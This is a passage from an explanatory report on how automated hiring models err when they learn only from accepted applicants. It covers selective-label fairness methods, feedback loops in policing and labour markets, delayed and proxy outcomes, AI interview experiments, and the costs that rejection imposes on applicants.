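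The repaired model performed about as well as one trained on everyone's outcomes, and ended closer to the stable model than any of the alternatives. The range for rejected applicants narrowed to about eight percentage points on average. Retraining on the accepted applicants from the last three rounds worked almost exactly as well as retraining on only those from the latest round, which suggests that a longer history of the same kind of data helps little. A method by Chang and Wiens, which fills in the missing outcomes with predictions, also matched the performance of the model trained on everyone's outcomes in versions where applicants reacted more strongly, so the worst-case approach isn't the only one that can work in this market.

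In the main tests, the researchers gave the lender the correct limit on how fast repayment chances change between similar people. A real lender with a strict cut-off couldn't learn this limit from its accepted borrowers, because two populations can look identical above the cut-off and differ below it. To estimate the limit instead, the researchers had to accept some simulated applicants at random. With 2,000 random acceptances, the estimate was 0.287, nearly twice the true value of 0.15, though using it barely affected the model's performance. Assuming such a limit also makes more sense for lending than for hiring. Repayment chances probably do change gradually with credit score, but it is hard to measure how different two résumés are, or to be sure that similar résumés belong to similar workers.

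### Fairness checks that always pass

An employer might try to catch these errors by checking, at each retraining, whether the model treats different groups equally. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires the model to accept the same share of suitable people from each group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (May 2026) that if you measure this using only accepted people, the gap between groups is always zero, because the share accepted is 100% for every group.

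Alternatively, a second model can predict the missing outcomes so that the gap can be measured across all applicants. Each group's result will then be off by its rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error among its rejected members. Suppose an employer rejects 90% of both groups and wants to compare the share of suitable applicants in each. If the predictions are right on average for one group and ten percentage points too high for the other, the measured gap will be wrong by nine points. A screening model trained to shrink the measured gap could do so through such errors, without becoming any fairer.

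The researchers' algorithm, SELLF, penalises the screening model for measured unfairness and for making the accepted group too different from the rejected group. The second penalty pushes the model to accept some people who resemble those it usually rejects, which improves its predictions about the people it still rejects. SELLF gives each applicant a probability of acceptance and decides at random using that probability, rather than applying a strict cut-off. Its guarantees assume overlap, but it is enough that each applicant would have had some chance of acceptance under at least one earlier version of the model.

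They tested SELLF in three simulations based partly on real data. Each simulation used a different definition of fairness, and they aimed for a gap of at most 0.05. They compared SELLF with an algorithm that only maximised reward and with POCAR, an existing fairness algorithm. In the lending simulation, each lender started with a balance of 1,000.

| Algorithm | Lending gap | Lending balance | Bail gap | School admission gap |
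|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| POCAR, outcomes of accepted people | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| POCAR, everyone's outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The lending results are the clearest. Given outcomes only for accepted people, POCAR behaved almost exactly like the algorithm that ignored fairness, because the gap it was meant to reduce always measured zero. SELLF nearly closed the gap without the missing outcomes, but the lender's gain fell from 625 to 246. A variant that violated the overlap assumption by always rejecting people with less than a 25% chance of acceptance still achieved a gap of 0.05.

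The other two simulations are less convincing. No algorithm met the target in school admissions, where past circumstances affected students' results more than the decisions did. In the bail simulation, POCAR did worse when it had everyone's outcomes than when it had only some of them, so the information the algorithms had doesn't explain all the differences between them.

### Why predictive policing has a different loop

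People often discuss hiring models alongside predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Both involve feedback loops, but in policing the ratings that don't get corrected are too high, rather than too low as in hiring.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% of the time in the other. In the long run, almost every patrol goes to the second neighbourhood. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols is random, and if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every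 split is equally likely.

The researchers also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of local drug use. Patrolling in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first area, but the urn model eventually assigned all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

When police overestimate crime in a neighbourhood, they send more patrols there, and the crimes those patrols record seem to justify sending them. An employer that overrates a group gets evidence of the mistake, because hiring produces records of failure as well as success. The urn model adds a ball when a patrol finds a crime but doesn't count the patrols that find nothing. If the police divided crimes found by patrols sent, they would eventually learn the true rates for both areas, as long as they kept visiting both.

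A hiring model can develop the same feedback loop as predictive policing if its developer counts successes without counting failures. The pymetrics method, which compares a client's current staff with random profiles, comes close to this. As an employer hires more people from one background, they make up more of the staff used to train the next model, which then favours similar applicants more strongly.

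Ensign and colleagues fixed the feedback loop by discarding patrols' crime records in proportion to each area's share of patrols. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the system discards 90% of the crimes they find there. This worked in their simulations, assuming that patrols find crime at its true rate. But it requires some records from the less-visited area, and an employer that never hires a certain kind of applicant has no performance records for them. The employer also has no equivalent of residents' crime reports, because nobody tells it when a rejected applicant does well elsewhere.

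### When a whole labour market makes the same mistake

If one employer wrongly stops hiring from a group, others might still hire from it and discover the mistake. Economists have asked whether a whole market can make the same mistake and keep making it. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the field, describes several models with such "learning traps".

In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) imagine a long series of firms that each hire one person. The candidates come from a majority and a minority group with the same distribution of skill. The firms are unprejudiced and share full records of how past hires performed. But they estimate how applications relate to skill separately for each group, because a recommendation letter, for example, may mean different things in different cultures. Each firm hires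 the candidate with the highest estimate. If the first few minority hires happen to do badly, the estimates for the whole group drop, and firms may never hire from it again. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation.

Whether the market recovers depends largely on how many majority candidates each minority candidate competes against. If every firm chooses between one candidate from each group, and candidates vary enough, the majority candidate will sometimes be so weak that even an underrated minority candidate looks better. The firm then hires the minority candidate, everyone sees the result, and the estimate improves. Komiyama and Noda prove that in this case the total skill lost through bad choices grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires. A hundred times as many hires leads to about ten times the loss, so the average loss per hire shrinks towards zero.

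When a job has many majority candidates, at least one of them nearly always looks good, so the lucky accident that would get a minority candidate hired almost never happens. The proof covers a simplified case with one recorded characteristic and one minority candidate per job. In that case, perpetual underestimation remains a substantial risk once the number of majority candidates per job exceeds the base-2 logarithm of the number of hires. For 1,000 hires, ten majority candidates per job are enough. In simulations with two minority candidates per job, the problem was rare with two majority candidates and became more common as that number rose to 10, 30 and 100.

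This is a problem for automated screening because an employer with thousands of applications for a position, as in the pymetrics records, will rarely run out of applicants who look better than the ones its model underrates.

Komiyama and Noda consider two remedies. One is a subsidy that encourages firms to explore by hiring from groups they know little about. The other is the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. The rule works when interviews reveal a lot, because a strong interview can then outweigh a low initial estimate of the candidate. The drawback of keeping it permanently is that it sometimes takes an interview place from a stronger majority candidate. In their simulation, firms that followed the rule for the first 100 hires and then stopped made better choices overall than firms that always or never followed it.

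Their model assumes that old records stay useful forever. *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, by Baek and Makhdoumi, instead assumes that only recent hires help a firm judge applicants, because jobs and applicants change. In this paper's model, a firm hires everyone whose estimated skill is above a fixed bar. When it has hired few people from a group lately, it finds that group's applicants harder to judge and gives less weight to anything impressive about them. Fewer of them then clear the bar, so the firm has even fewer recent hires to learn from next time.

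This process can settle at a steady hiring rate or end with no hiring from the group at all. With the values that Baek and Makhdoumi use for illustration, a firm that could judge skill perfectly would hire 16% of applicants. If it starts by hiring 5% of a group, the rate climbs to just under 7% and stays there. If it starts at 4%, the rate falls to zero. A small difference at the start can therefore leave two equally skilled groups with very different hiring rates. Smaller groups need a higher starting rate to avoid zero, and have lower hiring rates even when they avoid it. Since old data lose their value, a large burst of hiring from a neglected group does more lasting good in this model than the same number of hires spread over many years.

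They also simulated a firm that repeatedly refits a prediction model to its past hires. With perfect knowledge, the firm would have hired 30% of applicants. After 100 rounds, it was hiring either nobody or between 20% and 25%. Much of this shortfall came from regularisation, a routine technique that pulls a model's estimates towards a default value when data are scarce. The default here was zero, so a firm with few records underestimated everyone and stopped hiring. A more optimistic default would probably avoid this problem.

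The kind of job matters too. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) compares jobs where employers mainly notice successes, such as high-stakes sales, with jobs where they mainly notice failures, such as flying airliners. Suppose an employer has one position and two workers, and thinks the first is very slightly more likely to be good. In the sales job, each month without a big success lowers the employer's opinion of the first worker, and soon the employer thinks the two are equally likely to be good. From then on the employer treats them equally.

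In the flying job, each month without an accident raises the employer's opinion of the first worker, who keeps the job until an accident happens. The second worker is hired only if the first turns out to be bad. If about 60% of workers are good, the second has at most a 40% chance of ever getting the job, even though the two looked almost identical at the start. The gap between groups widens when jobs are scarce, and it persists even if disfavoured workers can offer to work for less.

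## Outcomes that arrive late or are replaced by easier measures

In the retraining examples, an employer learned at once whether each hire succeeded. In practice it may wait months to find out, so developers often train on something they can measure sooner. The delay affects how much an employer can learn even from the people it hired. However long it waits, it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done.

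### How long an employer waits

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) timed the stages of hiring at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines. Under the ordinary process with human interviewers, successful applicants typically heard from an interviewer within about half a day, got an offer decision 2.6 days later, and started work 12 days after that. The company judges its hiring by whether a recruit starts the job and stays for a month, so it usually knows the outcome about seven weeks after the application.

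Evidence about the quality of someone's work takes longer to arrive. Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, studied an insurance company that hired 10,765 sales agents between 2022 and 2025. Agents who reached a set sales target took a median of 109 days if they were hired before 2025 and 62 days if they were hired in 2025. Promotion often takes years and also depends on whether a more senior job becomes vacant.

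Researchers face the same wait. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026) describes a trial of AI-assisted CV screening that will collect performance reviews after 3, 6 and 12 months. The trial ends in December 2027, too early for a 12-month review of anyone hired after December 2026. Its primary outcomes are test, CV and interview scores, and job performance is a secondary outcome.

### Counting people who haven't left yet

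Suppose 3% of an employer's remaining recruits leave each month, and the employer counts a hire as successful if the person stays for a year. About 9% (1 − 0.97³) will have left after three months, and about 31% (1 − 0.97¹²) after twelve. A developer who labels everyone still there at three months a success therefore mislabels more than two thirds of the people who leave within the year.

If late leavers resembled early ones, the model would overestimate applicants' chances of success but might still rank them in roughly the right order. However, someone who quits in the second month because of the night shifts may have little in common with someone who leaves in the tenth month for a better job.

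Waiting a full year for every label would avoid this error but exclude everyone hired within the past year. Survival analysis, which medical statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can include these recent hires. It estimates the chance of leaving in each month on the job among the people still employed when that month begins.

Suppose the employer hires 100 people at the start of every month for a year. At the end of the year, 17.5% of the 1,200 recruits have left, which is far below the true one-year rate of 31% because most of them haven't been there for a year. Survival analysis uses all 1,200 to estimate the departure rate in the first month of employment, when 36 left. It can use only the first group hired to estimate the rate in the twelfth month, when about 2 of the group's remaining 72 members leave. Multiplying the twelve monthly chances of staying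 gives 69%, which matches the true departure rate of 31%. The method assumes that newer recruits will leave at the same rates as earlier ones did, and its estimates for the later months depend on few people.

Sales targets create the opposite problem, because successes show up early and failures take time to confirm. Shafiq set a cutoff of 122 days of service because 90% of successful agents had reached the target by then. Shafiq excluded newer agents unless they had already reached the target, so the measured success rate among newer agents was 100%. The distortion was modest because this rule excluded only 403 of the 3,623 agents hired in 2025. The reported success rate was 21.1%, but it would be 18.8% if none of the 403 succeeded and 29.9% if all did.

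Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014) offers a better way to treat pending cases. Chapelle's problem was that a customer may buy something days or weeks after clicking on an advertisement. The method estimates p, the chance that a case will ever succeed, together with S(t), the chance that an eventual success would still be pending after time t. A case with no success by time t then has this chance of succeeding later:

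p × S(t) / (1 − p + p × S(t))

Suppose 40% of agents eventually reach the target, and half of the remaining successes arrive in each 62-day period. An agent who hasn't reached it after 62 days still has a 0.2 / 0.8 = 25% chance of doing so. After 124 days the chance is 14%. Training can then count her as a partial failure, with a weight that increases the longer she goes without reaching the target.

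This works only if the developer correctly estimates how long agents take to succeed. A model fitted to the insurer's older agents, whose median was 109 days, would allow too much time for the newer ones. But the newer agents' median of 62 days may itself be too low, because someone hired late in 2025 could be counted as a success only if they succeeded quickly.

### What delay costs a learner

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) works out how delay affects a system that keeps learning as it makes decisions. It measures regret, the reward the system loses compared with always making the single best choice.

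If each choice has fixed odds of success, delay adds a limited amount to the regret. For each inferior choice, the added regret is at most the largest number of results outstanding at any time, multiplied by the gap between that choice's success rate and the best one's. Suppose an employer hires ten people a week from either of the two colleges in the retraining example, where 60% and 40% of graduates would succeed. If each result takes a year, up to 520 can be outstanding, so the employer loses at most 0.2 × 520 = 104 successful hires to delay. With a three-month wait, the limit is 26. The limit stays the same however many years the employer goes on hiring, so a large employer filling a job that changes little can reasonably wait for good labels.

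The guarantee is much weaker if the odds can change in any way. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run a separate copy of the learning algorithm for each outstanding result, so the employer might need 521 copies, each learning from a small fraction of the hires. For a typical algorithm, whose regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the upper limit on regret becomes about 23 times as large. They don't prove that every method must do this badly. A real labour market is probably somewhere between fixed odds and arbitrary change.

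Their result for fixed odds also assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Staff turnover violates this assumption. Three months after hiring 100 people, the employer in the earlier example has nine confirmed failures and no confirmed successes. A system that learned from each result as it arrived would predict that everyone fails.

### When the job changes during the wait

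The insurer's records suggest how quickly labels can go out of date. The success rate of its agents fell from 41.5% for those hired in 2022 to 21.1% for those hired in 2025, so a model trained on the 2022 group would have predicted about twice as many successes among the 2025 hires as the company got. Over the same period, annual hiring more than doubled and the main job board's share of hires rose from 44% to 67%. Shafiq can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the market or the new scoring system.

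An employer that waits a year for every outcome and retrains once a year trains each model on data that are 12 to 24 months old. By the time it replaces the model, those data are 24 to 36 months old.

Applications change too. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) argues that résumés have become less informative partly because applicants use language models to write them. Employers may have been able to learn something about an applicant from a well-written résumé in 2022 that they can't learn from one now, but a model trained on the 2022 hires would still score it highly. Early measures describe current applicants, which is a good reason to use them if they are informative enough about job performance.

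### What the easier measures record

A proxy outcome is an easier or earlier measure that stands in for the one an employer cares about. Each of the common ones has its own bias:

| Proxy outcome | What it records | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decision | Whom recruiters chose | Counts their mistaken rejections as failures |
| Interview pass | An interviewer's judgement | Rewards people who interview well |
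| Tenure | How long someone stayed | Mixes poor performance with other reasons for leaving |
| Manager rating | A manager's opinion of the work | Varies with the manager's standards and prejudices |

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known example of a model that learned from past hiring. According to *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Pick Your Employees* (Walsh, 2019), Amazon launched the tool in 2014, found a year later that it was biased against women and shut the programme down. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Developers could detect this bias without any outcomes for rejected women by checking which words lowered a score, but that check could not identify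 the women who would have done well.

The insurer had a similar but less obvious problem. Its recruiters had required insurance experience for years, so a model trained on their decisions would probably have learned to favour it. But 28.0% of agents with insurance experience on their profiles reached the sales target, compared with 33.7% of the others. These figures cover only people the company hired, so they don't show that applicants without insurance experience are better in general. The requirement also can't have been very strict, since only about a fifth of the agents listed such experience.

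Health care provides stronger evidence of the damage a proxy can do. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, which are easy to measure and tend to be higher for sicker people. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the percentage of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

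The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They could check the predictions against actual illness because the hospitals had medical records even for patients the software passed over, whereas employers have no comparable records for rejected applicants.

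Interview results are only fairly weakly related to job performance, though they seem closer to the job than past hiring decisions. Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* reports a 2024 meta-analysis by Wingate and colleagues of more than 30,000 people, in which interviews explained 9% of the variation in job performance, a correlation of 0.3. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of people who interview better than average also perform better than average at work, compared with 40% of those who interview worse than average. A model that predicted interview results perfectly would therefore still be wrong about how well many people would do the job.

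Tenure is easy to measure consistently, but people leave for different reasons. At PSG, about 59% of the recruits who left did so voluntarily, mainly to take another job, return to education or look after family. The employer dismissed most of the rest for absenteeism or failed performance checks. A model trained on tenure could learn to reject applicants likely to have childcare responsibilities, even if they would do the job well. It could also favour people who stay because they have few other options.

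Manager ratings are the most attractive of these measures because they describe the work itself. But the manager may have chosen the recruit or seen the software's score, and either could influence the rating. If managers rate people more generously because the software recommended them, retraining on those ratings will make the software look more accurate than it is.

Developers now also use language models to supply labels. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that this can become circular. If models from the same family generate, filter and judge the examples, a new system may score well because it favors the same style, without making better hiring decisions.

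### AI interviews and later job results

Several recent experiments have tested whether AI interviews help employers choose better people. How much they can show depends on which outcome the researchers measured. Aka and colleagues ran two experiments with micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. Its software interviews each applicant for 30–40 minutes and rates their skills.

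In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant either to recruiters who saw the interview report or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a résumé score. A hiring manager who didn't know which group each applicant came from then interviewed the people on both shortlists. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. The standard error was 8.5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

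The second experiment tested the interview as part of the whole hiring process, with 34,493 applicants for a junior software job. Finalists from the AI-interview group passed at a rate 20 percentage points higher, but with a standard error of 11.8 points, the data are also compatible with no effect.

In both experiments, the outcome is the result of another interview. An AI interview might predict the result of a human interview well because people who are good at interviews do better in both, even if they are no better at the job. Aka and colleagues acknowledge they had no data on retention or productivity after hiring.

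The researchers checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles five months after the second experiment. Among people invited to the AI interview, 41% of those shortlisted reported a new job, compared with 23% of those who passed the interview, 21% of those who failed it and 16% of those who never completed it. This is a rare case of researchers following applicants who didn't get through. But a new job doesn't show that a person would have succeeded in the one they applied for, and the small gap between those who passed and those who failed suggests that the measure mostly reflects how hard people were looking for work.

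Jabarian and Henkel followed applicants into the job. They randomly assigned 53,660 applications to either an AI interviewer or a human one, with human recruiters making the hiring decision in both groups. The results, scaled to 10,000 applications in each group, were:

| Stage reached | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 870 | 973 |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 |
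| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 |

The AI interviews led to 80 more people per 10,000 who lasted a month, an increase of 17%. Because people were randomly assigned to an AI or human interviewer, the ordinary process must have been losing suitable people, at least by the company's own standard. Some of them were wrongly rejected. The AI interviews also raised the share of people who started work after accepting an offer, so others would have received an offer but never started. The experiment can't identify which individuals the human interviews would have lost.

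Among people who started work, those interviewed by AI and those interviewed by humans stayed at the same rate, with about 82% of each group still employed after a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that AI-interviewed recruits who started the job were 6% more likely to stay, but in the paper that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started. AI interviews got more people into the job without lowering retention. In a survey, 48% of the company's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would lower retention, and 13% that they would raise it.

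A month is a short time in call-centre work, where by some US estimates up to 60% of staff leave each year. *Hiring heroes*, a blog post by Eightfold, which sells AI interviewing, says the study found a retention advantage of 16% to 18% for up to four months. The revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that only some of the hires had performance records, and that the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers and months. So the evidence on retention is much stronger than the evidence on work quality.

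Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2025), in *Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring*, trained an algorithm directly on the productivity of loan officers at a microfinance lender, using survey-based measures of behaviour and demographic information. Because the training data covered only existing staff, they tested the algorithm on the later performance of novice employees and then in a field experiment on hiring. The people it chose were marginally more productive than those chosen by managers, as measured by their work rather than by another interview.

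### Combining early measures to predict a late one

An employer can use surrogate methods to combine several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome, rather than choosing a single proxy. Athey, Chetty and colleagues developed a widely used version in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They tested it on a Californian job-training programme and found that employment over the first six quarters was enough to predict the programme's effect over nine years.

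To compare two screening models this way, an employer would use earlier hires whose one-year results it knows to fit a formula that predicts those results from measures such as attendance, early sales and a three-month review. It would then apply the formula to recent hires chosen with each model and compare the average predictions, nine months before the actual results are available.

The method assumes that the choice of screening model affects the final outcome Y only through the early measures S. Formally, Y must be independent of the screening model given S and the applicant's recorded features X. The relationship between early and late results must also be the same for old and new hires. Suppose a new model selects pushy salespeople whose customers buy quickly and cancel after six months. Early sales would be high, and the formula would wrongly predict success because pushiness was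 rarer among earlier hires.

The insurer's data suggest that this relationship can change. Among successful agents hired in 2025, reaching the sales target one day sooner was associated with about $54 more in annual premiums. Shafiq found no such relationship among agents hired earlier, though sales figures were missing for most of them, which could explain the difference. The typical successful agent also reached the target faster over time, while the share of agents who succeeded roughly halved. A manager who tracked only the speed of successful agents would have thought hiring was improving.

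Most early measures require the employer to hire someone first. Employers can interview applicants without hiring them, and AI has made interviews cheap. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an AI interview costs $1.30 to $3.03, so the employer in the running example could interview all 900 rejected applicants for about $1,200 to $2,700.

Suppose it interviews all 1,000 applicants without letting the results affect its decisions. Among the 100 people it hires, 80% of those who succeed in the job had passed the interview, as had 30% of those who fail. Among the 900 it rejects, 390 people pass, or 43.3%. If q is the suitable share of the rejected group, then

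0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.433

which gives a q of about 27%, or 240 people. The employer has now estimated its mistaken rejections without hiring any of them. It still can't tell exactly who they are, because only 192 of the 390 who passed are suitable.

The estimate depends on the interview working equally well for both groups. If suitable people in the rejected group do worse in the interview and only 60% of them pass, the employer will see 342 passes and estimate 144 mistaken rejections instead of 240. Many people may also decline to take part. In both of Aka and colleagues' experiments, about three quarters of the applicants invited to an AI interview never completed it, even though they were still being considered for the job.

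## Harm to rejected applicants, and why it does not reach the model

An employer could pay to interview the people it rejected, but it sees little financial reason to. A mistaken rejection mostly harms the applicant, and the employer normally has no record of that harm.

### What a rejection can cost

The effect of a rejection is hard to measure because the people employers reject differ from the people they hire in ways that also affect their later lives. A hiring test with a pass mark helps, since applicants who score just above and just below it should be nearly alike. Bee and Narayan (2026), in *Large-Scale Public Hiring and Labor Market Outcomes*, studied the test for temporary jobs on the 2010 US census, which drew 3.9 million applicants for about 850,000 positions. Applicants generally needed a score of 70, which someone could reach by knowing four of the 30 answers and guessing the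 rest, and only 6% scored lower.

Passing raised a person's chance of getting a census job by six percentage points, because the Census Bureau hired mostly high scorers. To estimate the effect of the job itself, Bee and Narayan divided the jump in later employment at the pass mark by the jump in hiring. They found in tax records that people who got a job because they had just passed were about 25 percentage points more likely to be employed in the years up to 2023. These people also earned nearly $6,000 more a year, so missing the job cost similar people about $76,000 over 13 years.

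That estimate is less certain than it looks, because a 25-point effect on 6% of people is a difference of only 1.5 percentage points between everyone just above the pass mark and everyone just below it. Small differences between the two groups could therefore affect the result. The share of men was three points lower just above the mark, and men accounted for the whole long-term effect, but the two groups had similar employment records before the census. The jobs also came during and just after a deep recession, when other work was scarce.

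Rejection did much less harm to most applicants. The bureau ranked people with equal scores at random, so Bee and Narayan could also compare similar applicants with higher scores. Most of these people would have found other work without a census job. Getting one made them 22 percentage points more likely to be employed in 2010, but the effect was gone by 2011.

Low scorers gained the most from being hired, but they were also more than twice as likely as higher scorers to lose the job for misconduct or unsatisfactory work. People the bureau dismissed still had later employment similar to that of people it kept. Rejection can therefore do great harm to someone who would have done the job badly.

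A rejection can also leave a newcomer with nothing to show the next employer. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, ran an experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace for remote work. Pallais randomly chose 952 people to hire from 3,767 who had applied for about ten hours of data entry at $3 an hour or less, and publicly rated those who did the work. Among people with no previous job on the site, an ordinary rating raised the share who found other work there within two months from 12% to 30%, and average earnings from $10 to $27. People with previous jobs gained nothing from an ordinary rating. Newcomers' prospects improved only once the ratings were public, which suggests that the evidence of their ability helped them more than the work itself.

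Some people respond to rejection by searching less. In *Ignorance is bliss?*, Zizzamia (2025) had 203 young people in Cape Town play a game in which they repeatedly chose between "searching" for a new job and "staying" in their current one. Searching paid 10% more, but players who searched learned after every round if they had failed, while those who stayed didn't get the bad news until the end. In the first round 65% chose to search, and within six rounds this fell to 45%. Players searched 21–26% less than in versions of the game without the constant rejections. They knew the odds from the start, so they gave up money just to avoid hearing bad news. The stakes were small, though, and real applicants may react differently.

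The evidence from real job searches is weaker. HCAMag's *Job search fatigue* reports that the jobs site Glassdoor found more than 53% of workers had paused a search to protect their mental health, but the figure doesn't separate rejection from the other strains of job hunting. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment can use up savings, damage physical and mental health, and make later interviews less likely. A long series of rejections might cause all of this, though a single one rarely does.

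### When someone has to be rejected

One objection is that an employer with a fixed number of places has to reject someone. In the running example, 300 suitable applicants compete for 100 places. A perfect model would fill every place with a suitable person and still reject the other 200. So of the 240 mistaken rejections, 200 result from the shortage of places, and only 40 from the model giving places to people who did badly.

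To correct one of those 40 errors, the employer would have to reject the person it hired instead. The net harm to applicants from each error is therefore what rejection cost the person turned away minus what it would have cost the person hired. If every rejection costs $5,000, correcting all 40 errors gives the employer 40 better workers but leaves the applicants' total loss at $4.5 million, because 900 people are still rejected. If rejection cost the 40 suitable people $9,000 each and would have cost the 40 people hired in their place $4,000 each, the errors did $200,000 of net harm.

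The census results suggest that such differences can be large, since a job had a lasting effect on people at the pass mark and hardly any on high scorers. But Bee and Narayan could not tell whether the low scorers who kept working took jobs that would have gone to other people.

Two experiments differ on how much some workers gain at others' expense. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) found that a job-placement programme helped unemployed young people find stable work, but partly at the expense of eligible people who didn't get the help. The gains were temporary, and the programme had very little net benefit. Pallais compared 74 job categories on oDesk and found that total employment rose and average wages fell in those the experiment affected most. Under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the costs. The results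 probably differ because the placement programme mainly changed who got the available jobs, while Pallais's ratings gave employers new information about whom to hire.

The objection also applies to a whole labour market. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider algorithmic monoculture, in which every employer uses the same algorithm. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs and all the employers share one ranking, the bottom ten end up without work. Ten people would still end up without work if each employer had its own ranking, though probably a different ten. Hedden and Raghavan point out that even with a shared ranking, an applicant rejected by one employer won't necessarily be rejected by all of them, because the runner-up for one job may be the best candidate left for the next.

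This is a good reply to the claim that a shared algorithm must leave more people unemployed, but it doesn't settle how much harm unemployed people suffer, which depends on whether the same people miss out each time. Ten people out of work for a year lose 120 months of work in total, and so do twenty people out of work for six months. But if a second six months does more damage than the first, as the research on long unemployment suggests, the ten suffer more harm in total.

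### Where the information stops

An employer sees the effects of a bad hire directly. It pays the wages, a manager spends time on the problem, and the personnel system records the dismissal. In the running example, the employer has records of 40 bad hires but no comparable records for the 240 suitable people it rejected.

In the census study, the Census Bureau's own personnel records showed whom it had dismissed. But to find out how the jobs affected the people who got them and what happened to those who didn't, Bee and Narayan had to link the applications to restricted tax records, which an ordinary employer can't do.

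Rejected applicants usually don't know why they were rejected. Someone who has had ten rejections can't easily tell whether the same model assessed her each time. If she doesn't know which score was wrong, she can't tell anyone how to correct it.

Employers have little financial reason to find out. Suppose a good hire is worth $10,000 to an employer and a bad hire costs it $15,000. An applicant whose chance of success is p is then worth

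10,000p − 15,000(1 − p)

to the employer, which is positive when p is above 60%. If the employer also had to count a $5,000 loss to everyone it rejected, it would gain from hiring anyone with a chance above 40%. Without that cost, it sensibly rejects people whose hiring would do more good than harm overall. If the number of places is fixed, adding the same $5,000 for everybody would leave the ranking unchanged. The employer would need to know how much each person stood to lose, and it has no such figures.

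Pallais explains a related problem, which arises even if applicants' losses don't count. An employer who hires a newcomer pays to find out how able she is, but other employers can see how she did and bid up her pay, so she gets much of the benefit. Newcomers would often accept less for the chance, but they usually can't pay an employer to hire them, and a minimum wage may limit how little they can accept. Employers therefore hire fewer newcomers than would be best for everyone. In the experiment, Pallais spent an average of $16.64 to hire each worker, and the work had no commercial use. Over the next six months, the job raised a worker's other earnings on the site by an estimated $66.

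New screening tools can shift more of the work of hiring to applicants. Aka and colleagues tested AI interviews in an experiment on a junior software job. They estimate that the interviews cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82 and saved the employer about $4,300. Applicants spent roughly 4,170 hours on the interviews, or 53 hours for each hour the recruiters saved, but the employer's budget would include only the recruiters' hours.

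Automated rejection was already common before employers began using language models to read résumés. Bommasani and colleagues cite *Hidden Workers: Untapped Talent*, a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture based on a survey of employers, for the estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. They also cite it for the claim that when the software doesn't recommend an applicant, the employer is likely to reject that person without anyone looking at the application. The economist Sarah Bana, one of Bommasani's co-authors, said in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that her impression was that firms often aren't fully aware of what their filters do to the applicant pool.

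The vendor has even less access to the evidence than its customer, the employer, which may never send it any records of job performance. At pymetrics, clients influenced a model mainly by choosing which current employees would serve as positive examples. A client that discovered a mistaken rejection could not easily correct the model this way, because the rejected person wasn't on its staff.

Even if the vendor knew what a rejected applicant had lost, that loss would not affect the model under the usual training method, because someone who isn't in the training data has no effect on how well the model fits its labels. Pymetrics drew its negative examples at random from the profiles in its database. If those profiles included past applicants, an excellent applicant whom one client had rejected could have served as a negative example for another client's model.

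### Four million applications through one vendor

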